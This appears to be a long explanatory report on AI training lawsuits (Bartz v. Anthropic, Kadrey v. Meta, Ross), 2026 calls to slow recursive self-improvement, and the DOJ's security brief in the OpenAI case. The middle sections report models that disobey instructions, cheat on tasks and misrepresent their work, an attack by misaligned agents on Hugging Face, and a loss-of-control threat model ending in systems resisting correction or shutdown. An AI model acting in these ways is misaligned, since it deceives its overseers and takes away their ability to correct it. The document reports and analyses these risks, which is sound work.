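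Paying authors is much more practical than asking all of them in advance. Radio stations, for example, pay collecting societies, which divide the money among songwriters, so the stations don't have to negotiate with each one. A similar levy on AI companies could pay authors who had never agreed to anything, which would satisfy their claim to payment but not their claim to consent. That might be enough for many authors. All thirteen who sued Meta said they were open to licensing their books for training. But the fee for each book might be small, because no single book makes much difference to a model.

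The piracy claim is that Anthropic knowingly took for free books that other readers have to buy or borrow. In Anthropic's defence, authors get nothing from second-hand sales, so they are no worse off financially than if the company had bought second-hand copies, as it later did. But somebody once bought each second-hand copy new, and a buyer takes it out of circulation, whereas a pirate site can supply any number of downloads from one copy. Anthropic's own lawyer told Alsup that letting researchers take any textbook they wanted "would destroy the academic publishing market". The complaint is about fairness, so Bartz can make it without proving that she lost a sale.

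The last claim is about authors' livelihoods, since people can use a model to cheaply produce books that compete with the ones it trained on. The usual reply is that competition wrongs nobody, and that writers have always lost readers to people who learned from them. The strength of this reply depends on the scale of the competition, which became the main issue in the Meta case.

Even if no output ever copies a book, the piracy claim stands, because the wrong was complete once the download finished. The claim to payment also stands, because it rests on what went into the model. So does the claim about livelihoods, since one romance novel can take another's readers without repeating a sentence of it. The claim to consent stands in its weaker form. Outputs that copy nothing do refute the charge that the chatbot gives books away, but Bartz and the other plaintiffs never made that charge.

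### Fair use and Alsup's ruling

Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Commercial uses are somewhat less likely to be fair.
- **Nature of the work.** Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work gets more than published work.
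- **Amount.** The copier should take no more than is reasonable for the purpose.
- **Market effect.** Copying that takes sales or other protected income from the original is less likely to be fair.

On 23 June 2025 Alsup applied these factors separately to the copies Anthropic made for training, the books it bought and scanned, and the pirated books in its library.

| Factor | Copies for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
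|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" because the books exist to be read, while Anthropic used them to build a tool that produces new text. He accepted the copying of whole books for training because Anthropic needed an enormous amount of good writing and none of the copies reached the public. On market effect, he assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works. He compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competitors, and held that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition.

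The scanning was fair for the narrower reason that Anthropic had paid for each print copy and replaced it with one digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search.

Anthropic argued that downloading the pirated books was also fair use because it had done so for training. Alsup disagreed. The company had kept all of them, including those it had decided never to train on, so he treated building the library as a separate use. He doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file straight after training, but he didn't have to decide that. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies and the resulting damages.

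Groups that represent authors and other creators disagreed about the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) called Alsup's analysis "thoughtful and well-reasoned". Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accused him of glossing over the harm to authors' markets, though it welcomed what he said about piracy.

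### The settlement

The case settled before trial. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work when the infringement is willful, and the eventual list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, slightly more than $3,000 a work, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two largest pirate collections. The Authors Guild defended the amount, arguing that courts rarely award the maximum, especially for large numbers of works, and that appeals could have delayed payment for years.

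Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes Judge Alsup's initial worry, in September 2025, that the deal was being "forced down the throat of authors". Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million requested to about $101.5 million, and the awards to the class representatives, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, from $50,000 to $15,000 each. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who divided the remaining money by the 440,490 claimed works and got $3,127 per work.

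Many authors will get half of that or nothing. If a publishing contract is still in force, author and publisher split the payment equally by default. The publisher Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. Books without a timely copyright registration didn't qualify, and registering them is often the publisher's job. One author complained that her publisher had failed to register three of her books and would still take half the money for the two it had registered. The settlement paid the owners of registered copyrights, a group that only partly overlaps with the people whose writing Anthropic used.

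Some people objected to the low payments and the registration rule, but Martínez-Olguín overruled them. Two groups of lawyers then appealed over fees in August. At the end of the month, a class member appealed the settlement itself, which could delay the payments.

The settlement is narrow for its size. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports, citing the official settlement website, that the authors gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and kept any claims about what Claude produces. The money was compensation for Anthropic's piracy of their books. Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic owed them nothing for the training, so an author whose books the company had only bought and scanned received nothing.

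The settlement is also relevant to the argument that paying authors is impractical. People filed claims for 91 percent of the listed works, while by some estimates the average claim rate in class actions is below 10 percent. So developers can find most copyright holders if they offer enough money. But the list contained only registered works, which are the easiest to trace, and the process took many months and required a court's authority.

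### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Alsup's ruling. He also ruled for the AI company, but most of his reasoning favours authors. He expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because of what he called market dilution.

The theory is that a model can harm the market for a book even if its output copies none of the book. People use the model to produce large numbers of books in the same genre, and some readers buy those instead. Chhabria didn't think this would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, because her readers want her books in particular, but it might stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. He expected typical romance and spy novels to suffer more than classics, and gardening guides to suffer a lot. Because copyright exists to give people a reason to create,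 he considered this harm the most important part of the analysis.

He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. A child who learns to write well may produce a few books in a lifetime, while one person with a language model can produce any number, with very little time or creativity.

Chhabria is right about the difference in scale, but scale alone doesn't show that a developer has wronged anyone. Many inventions have ruined a trade without their inventors owing it anything. Here, though, the authors' books helped to make the competing product. Chhabria therefore took as his baseline a market with models that hadn't trained on copyrighted books, rather than a market with no models. If models trained only on old and licensed texts could flood the market almost as well, authors would lose their incomes without anyone having used their work. They might then have a claim on society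 for help, but hardly one against Anthropic or Meta. Chhabria thought that copyrighted books made models considerably better at long and creative writing, which is plausible, but nobody in the case had measured how much that affected sales.

The theory failed in court for lack of evidence. The thirteen authors hadn't mentioned it in their complaint, and later offered little more than an expert's reference to reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found no visible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria wrote that his ruling meant only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", and that it didn't bind anyone else.

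The plaintiffs' main argument was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria and Alsup both rejected this kind of argument because it is circular. Every unlicensed use involves an unpaid fee, so if courts counted that fee as harm, copyright holders would always win on market effect, and judges would be assuming that the copier needed a licence when that was the question they had to decide. Courts therefore ignore lost fees for transformative uses. This is sensible as law, but it doesn't show that authors deserve no fee.

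The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, and so found them transformative as well. They differed partly because Chhabria had no evidence that Meta had kept books for other uses. But he also thought calling a download piracy "begs the question" of whether it was lawful, whereas Alsup thought a person who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop".

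Chhabria's theory in *Kadrey* threatens AI companies far more than the reasoning in *Bartz* does, though the official labels could make him seem the friendlier judge. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a short summary of the case, gives the outcome as "Mixed Result", while its *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* gives "Fair use found".

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first ruling on AI training from a federal appeals court seems to have been the Third Circuit's of 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. A start-up called Ross Intelligence used 2,243 headnotes without permission to train a competing search tool. The court held that this wasn't fair use.

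The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Ross argued that the headnotes weren't original enough for copyright, since they summarise public documents. The judges replied that editors use judgement in choosing what to include. They also found that three of the four fair use factors weighed against Ross, mainly because it had used the headnotes to help people find court opinions, as Thomson Reuters already did. Ross's lawyers have said they will appeal to the Supreme Court.

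According to The Rio Times, the court found Ross's use only minimally transformative and distinguished the case from those about generative AI because Ross's tool couldn't generate new text. But it also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, a kind of loss that Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count. They probably refused because they considered training a chatbot highly transformative, which meant the rule against counting lost fees applied.

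The ruling offers authors a little encouragement. It would help them most against a developer that trained a model specifically to write books like theirs, because that developer would be competing with them as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. Chhabria had suggested in a footnote that training such a model could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one.

### What the law leaves open

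No appeals court had ruled on training generative AI when The Rio Times reviewed the cases on 5 November 2026. A federal court in Manhattan was hearing a large group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, some of them by news publishers. OpenAI asked that court on 4 September to rule that training on news articles was fair use, three days after the Justice Department filed a brief in the same case. The judge hadn't decided by November.

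The Copyright Office had concluded in a May 2025 report, a few weeks before the California rulings, that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't. Non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce works in its outputs was likely to be fair, and copying pirated works to make competing content was unlikely to be. The office noted that companies were already signing licensing deals in some sectors and considered it too early for the government to intervene.

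Even a clear Supreme Court ruling would settle less than both sides tend to suppose. American copyright exists to encourage people to create, so judges ask whether a kind of copying would discourage them. Authors who say that Anthropic owes them a share of what it earns from their work are making a claim about what they deserve, and they could be right even if they would all have written the same books without it. If the companies won the right to train without paying, they could still choose to pay, or Congress could make them. Authors might not get to decide how their work is used even if they won, because Congress could replace the need for their permission with a compulsory licence.

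The authors' claims don't depend on whether a model is dangerous, and most don't depend on how capable it is. Anthropic would have wronged the same authors in 2021 and 2022 even if its first models had been useless. The claim to payment grows with the revenue from the models, and the claim about livelihoods depends on a model writing well enough to attract readers, but neither requires a model that could attack a network or resist correction. Measures against those dangers therefore do little for authors. If Anthropic stopped building more powerful models, it could still sell the ones already trained on their books.

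## Calls in 2026 to slow AI that improves AI

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began asking the whole AI industry to slow down, though Anthropic kept building more powerful models. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in July, and a group of prominent researchers published a paper on the same worry in September. All of them were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that process becomes fast enough, people might lose control of the systems it produces. Their argument is a clear case of the existential framing because the danger they describe comes from the AI systems themselves rather than from a hostile state.

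### Who asked for what

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. The Next Web reported that 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed it at launch, asking Washington for a way to slow AI. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

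The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier to sign. The signatories turned to a government because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

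Amodei went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continued. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
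- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He now thought an extra year or two of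 work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do very little about recursive self-improvement, which depends on the models a company uses internally. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

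*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) asks governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain this automation, and prepare for its consequences. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Under the proposals, companies would report standard measures to governments and auditors. Governments might also require tests before a company uses a new system internally, limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and develop ways to pause particular research work in data centres. The paper acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

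### How AI improves AI

The idea is older than the technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". With today's AI models, the process would work like this:

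1. Researchers at an AI company use a model to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next.
2. This work produces a model that is better at research, or one that does the same research with less computing power.
3. The company puts the new model to work almost immediately. It doesn't have to build a factory first, as it would for a new chip.
4. The company now has the equivalent of a larger and more skilled research staff, so the next model may arrive sooner.
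5. The models take over more of the work with each round, until people contribute little or nothing.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to eight hours, so this computing power could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that models will match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, but even the bottom of the range is hundreds of times larger than the research staff of any AI company.

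People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways, which causes some needless disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says no such system exists yet. Amodei uses it for the whole process, including the stage where people still direct the work, so he could write in September that it was starting to happen.

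### From faster research to lost control

Faster research isn't dangerous in itself. Amodei and Chan and colleagues get from there to a loss of control through a longer argument, which needs roughly these premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. Each improvement will then make the next one come faster, despite diminishing returns and other obstacles.
3. This will go on long enough to produce systems that far surpass human experts.
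4. Some of those systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend.
5. Developers won't find and correct those goals in time, because safety research and oversight will speed up less than capabilities do.
6. Companies will use the systems anyway, for important work and with wide access to computers.
7. Systems that capable will be able to stop people from correcting them or switching them off.

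The evidence is strongest on unintended goals. Current models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and no one ordered the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so. It is harder to judge whether oversight will fall behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to spot problems in it, and that a misaligned model could corrupt its successor's training.

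But AI can speed up safety research too. An experiment Anthropic published in April tested how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer well to full-sized models, though, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Safety research often lacks such a clear score, so AI may help it less than it helps capabilities research.

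Nobody has yet observed a system that people couldn't switch off, so the last premise is an extrapolation. The argument also depends on all seven premises being true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is about 21 percent, and at 50 percent each, it is below 1 percent. People who agree that every step is possible can therefore disagree greatly about the danger.

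The case for slowing AI holds even without an intelligence explosion. AI could reach the same dangerous level through steady progress, and faster research would get it there sooner. Suppose safety researchers need four years, and AI would reach that level in four years at the old pace. If progress doubles, they have only two. This is why Amodei talks mainly about buying time.

### A model of the feedback loop

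A simple equation shows when self-improvement would gather speed. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if p is above 1, stay the same length if p equals 1, and get longer if p is below 1.

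If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and so on. These times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months, so in the equation infinitely many doublings occur within five years. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

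| Doublings | A grows by a factor of | Months if each takes 0.8 times the last (p ≈ 1.32) | Months if all take equally long (p = 1) | Months if each takes 1.1 times the last (p ≈ 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 54 | 120 | 191 |
| Endless | No limit | 60 | Never finishes | Never finishes |

After two doublings, the three cases are only about three months apart, less than the error in most measurements of AI progress. By the time the data clearly showed an explosion, much of it would be over. This is a strong reason to prepare early, but it also means that the absence of a visible slowdown isn't evidence for an explosion.

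Chan and colleagues use the same equation with p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They assume that AI does all the research and that the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to A. An analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research gives average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

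These estimates are very uncertain. Progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1, and for two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for this ratio extends below 1, down to 0.38 in one case. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the number of researchers from author counts on published papers, and their data come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some of the progress they attribute to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimated ratio too high.

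The equation also omits several limits. Experiments need computing power, and if they have to grow with the largest models, better software alone can't produce an explosion. Training data may run short in fields such as biology, where a model can't quickly check its own answers. Large training runs can take three months or more, but in the 0.8 case the eighth doubling takes only two and a half months. Companies might get around this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. And no physical process can improve infinitely in five years, so p must eventually fall below 1, though the improvement before then could be small or enormous.

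The assumption that AI does all the research matters just as much. If AI made 90 percent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic already faces it, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two quantities in place of A: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks that AI still can't do eventually limit the gains from the second.

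### Measuring the speedup

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

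Anthropic also tests its models' research skills. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But this task has a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic also tested judgement by asking models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview gave a better answer than the researcher 64 percent of the time, according to another Claude model that knew how the session had ended. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models gave a better answer only about 20 percent of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

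In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error they share could distort the whole series. The index also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the rest.

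In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This does not rule out a large effect, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5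 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

On those central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, slightly short of a doubling. So METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict the system card. However, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

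Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. The answers could still be consistent with the company's overall pace only doubling. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the speed of the other half, the work overall would go about 1.8 times as fast.

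METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view had changed several times during the study.

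Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said publishing the details would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears recursive self-improvement, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

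An explosion requires the loop to keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, so a doubled pace alone isn't one. Tom Cunningham and colleagues study this condition in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite that paper for the conclusion that the productivity gains from AI hadn't reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's figures fit that conclusion. They show that the feedback is now large enough to measure at one company, but a single change of pace can't show whether each doubling will take less time than the last.

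### Objections

The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That was a fair reading of the public record at the time. Much of the apparent acceleration in METR's later analysis comes from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz admits that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. METR's report weakens the case for Naam's doubts, but the evidence comes from one company and is mostly secret.

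Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, doubts that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, they may keep getting better at the parts of research that have clear scores but never learn to choose a worthwhile problem. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This shows that models can speed up research without great insight, but not that they can do research without people, which the alarming versions of the equation assume.

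The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general criticism of the idea of an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, and even exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance. Ho and Whitfill's estimates partly answer the first point, because they account for ideas getting harder to find and still suggest acceleration. But they measure how efficiently software uses computing power, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency might make a model only somewhat more intelligent. Chan and colleagues also concede that their assumption about how efficiency translates into effective researchers is questionable.

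The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adapt. In their view, AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, and people can keep control through familiar methods such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

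Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that much of the economy will adopt AI slowly. Anthropic also writes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But the loop in which AI improves AI runs inside a few companies that adopt new models almost at once, as the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude shows, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case on control. OpenAI says its ordinary monitoring would have given warning of the attack on Hugging Face. If such methods keep working on more capable systems, the existential argument loses its premise about oversight. Those who want pacing reply that companies need time to find out whether the methods will keep working.

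### Competition inside the existential framing

People who fear losing control of AI also fear losing to a competitor, which affects what they will promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

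There is a serious argument for the change. As Anthropic wrote in June, if one company paused alone, it would mainly change who was in front, and a less careful company might take its place. But a company with a large lead can pause with little risk of losing it, whereas in a close race every company is tempted to cut corners on safety, as Armstrong and colleagues showed with a model of such a race. The policy therefore drops the promise in a close race, when the public most needs it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

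Amodei's own proposals include the same condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China, with restrictions on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Their joining would remove only the objection about authoritarian states. Mowshowitz also finds little argument in the essay for the belief that companies can build AI safely.

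Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some cynics called Amodei's September essay marketing for Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed in November. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

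Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone. The difference shows roughly how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. If each doubling requires one new model and progress stops during the wait, ten doublings in the 0.8 case of the earlier equation take 54 months with no wait, about 58 with a 14-day wait and about 83 with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait also rules out infinitely many doublings in a finite time, because no doubling can be shorter than the wait. In practice, older models would keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be smaller.

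## The US government's security argument in the OpenAI copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles without permission. Like Andrea Bartz and the other authors who sued Anthropic, the newspaper says a company built a valuable product from other people's work and owes them for it. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI, arguing in part that making AI companies pay for training text would weaken the country against its rivals.

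### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI had made a stronger version of this argument eighteen months earlier. On 13 March 2025 its vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security". He had "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data, and wrote that if American companies were left without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

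Lehane cited no evidence about how Chinese developers get their data. More importantly, he treated fair use as the only way for American companies to get theirs, although OpenAI already buys licences. The Associated Press is one of several companies with paid agreements that let OpenAI train on their news stories (Waldvogel, 2026). Losing in court would make data more expensive, and some owners would refuse to sell, but these setbacks would fall far short of losing the AI race.

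Lehane also accused the Chinese Communist Party of regarding violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". This was consistent with his asking for free use of American books and articles, because fair use doesn't violate copyright. But the authors and newspapers dispute that training is a fair use.

Among other things, he asked the government to watch the copyright lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. In October 2025 a group backed by large technology companies urged the Justice Department to intervene (Schliep, 2025, *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*). The department did so on 1 September 2026. The lobbying may not have caused the intervention, since the administration already wanted fewer restrictions on AI developers.

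### The security argument in steps

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view on a case it isn't a party to. According to the copyright scholar Matthew Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the department doesn't need the court's permission to file one, and the judge is free to ignore it (Sag, 2026). This seems to have been the government's first intervention in the many lawsuits over AI training, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*.

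The security argument in the statement has roughly these steps:

1. AI is critical to American defence.
2. If developers had to pay for licences to train on copyrighted text, American AI companies would progress more slowly.
3. Competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property wouldn't have this burden.
4. A licensing requirement would therefore help foreign adversaries and threaten national security.
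5. The court should therefore reject the claim that training on copyrighted text violates copyright.

The department supported the first step of its argument by listing military uses such as analysing intelligence, improving drones and other weapons, and making battlefield recommendations, according to The Insider's *Минюст США поддержал обучение ИИ на защищенных авторским правом текстах*, a report in Russian. For the fourth step, Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, quotes a warning that burdensome rules would favour "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered".

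The department claimed less than some of OpenAI's defenders do. An article on Lawfare calls copyright lawsuits an "existential threat" to leading American AI labs, meaning a threat to the companies' survival, not humanity's. The Insider reports that the department expressly declined to call paid licensing an existential threat, and said only that it would at least slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, quotes a footnote in which the department took "no position" on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. REVERA's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* adds that the footnote mentions publishers who already license paywalled content.

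This caution makes the argument more believable but also weaker. A judge might not need to consider much else if licensing would destroy the American AI industry, but if it would only slow the industry down, the strength of the argument depends on how large the slowdown would be.

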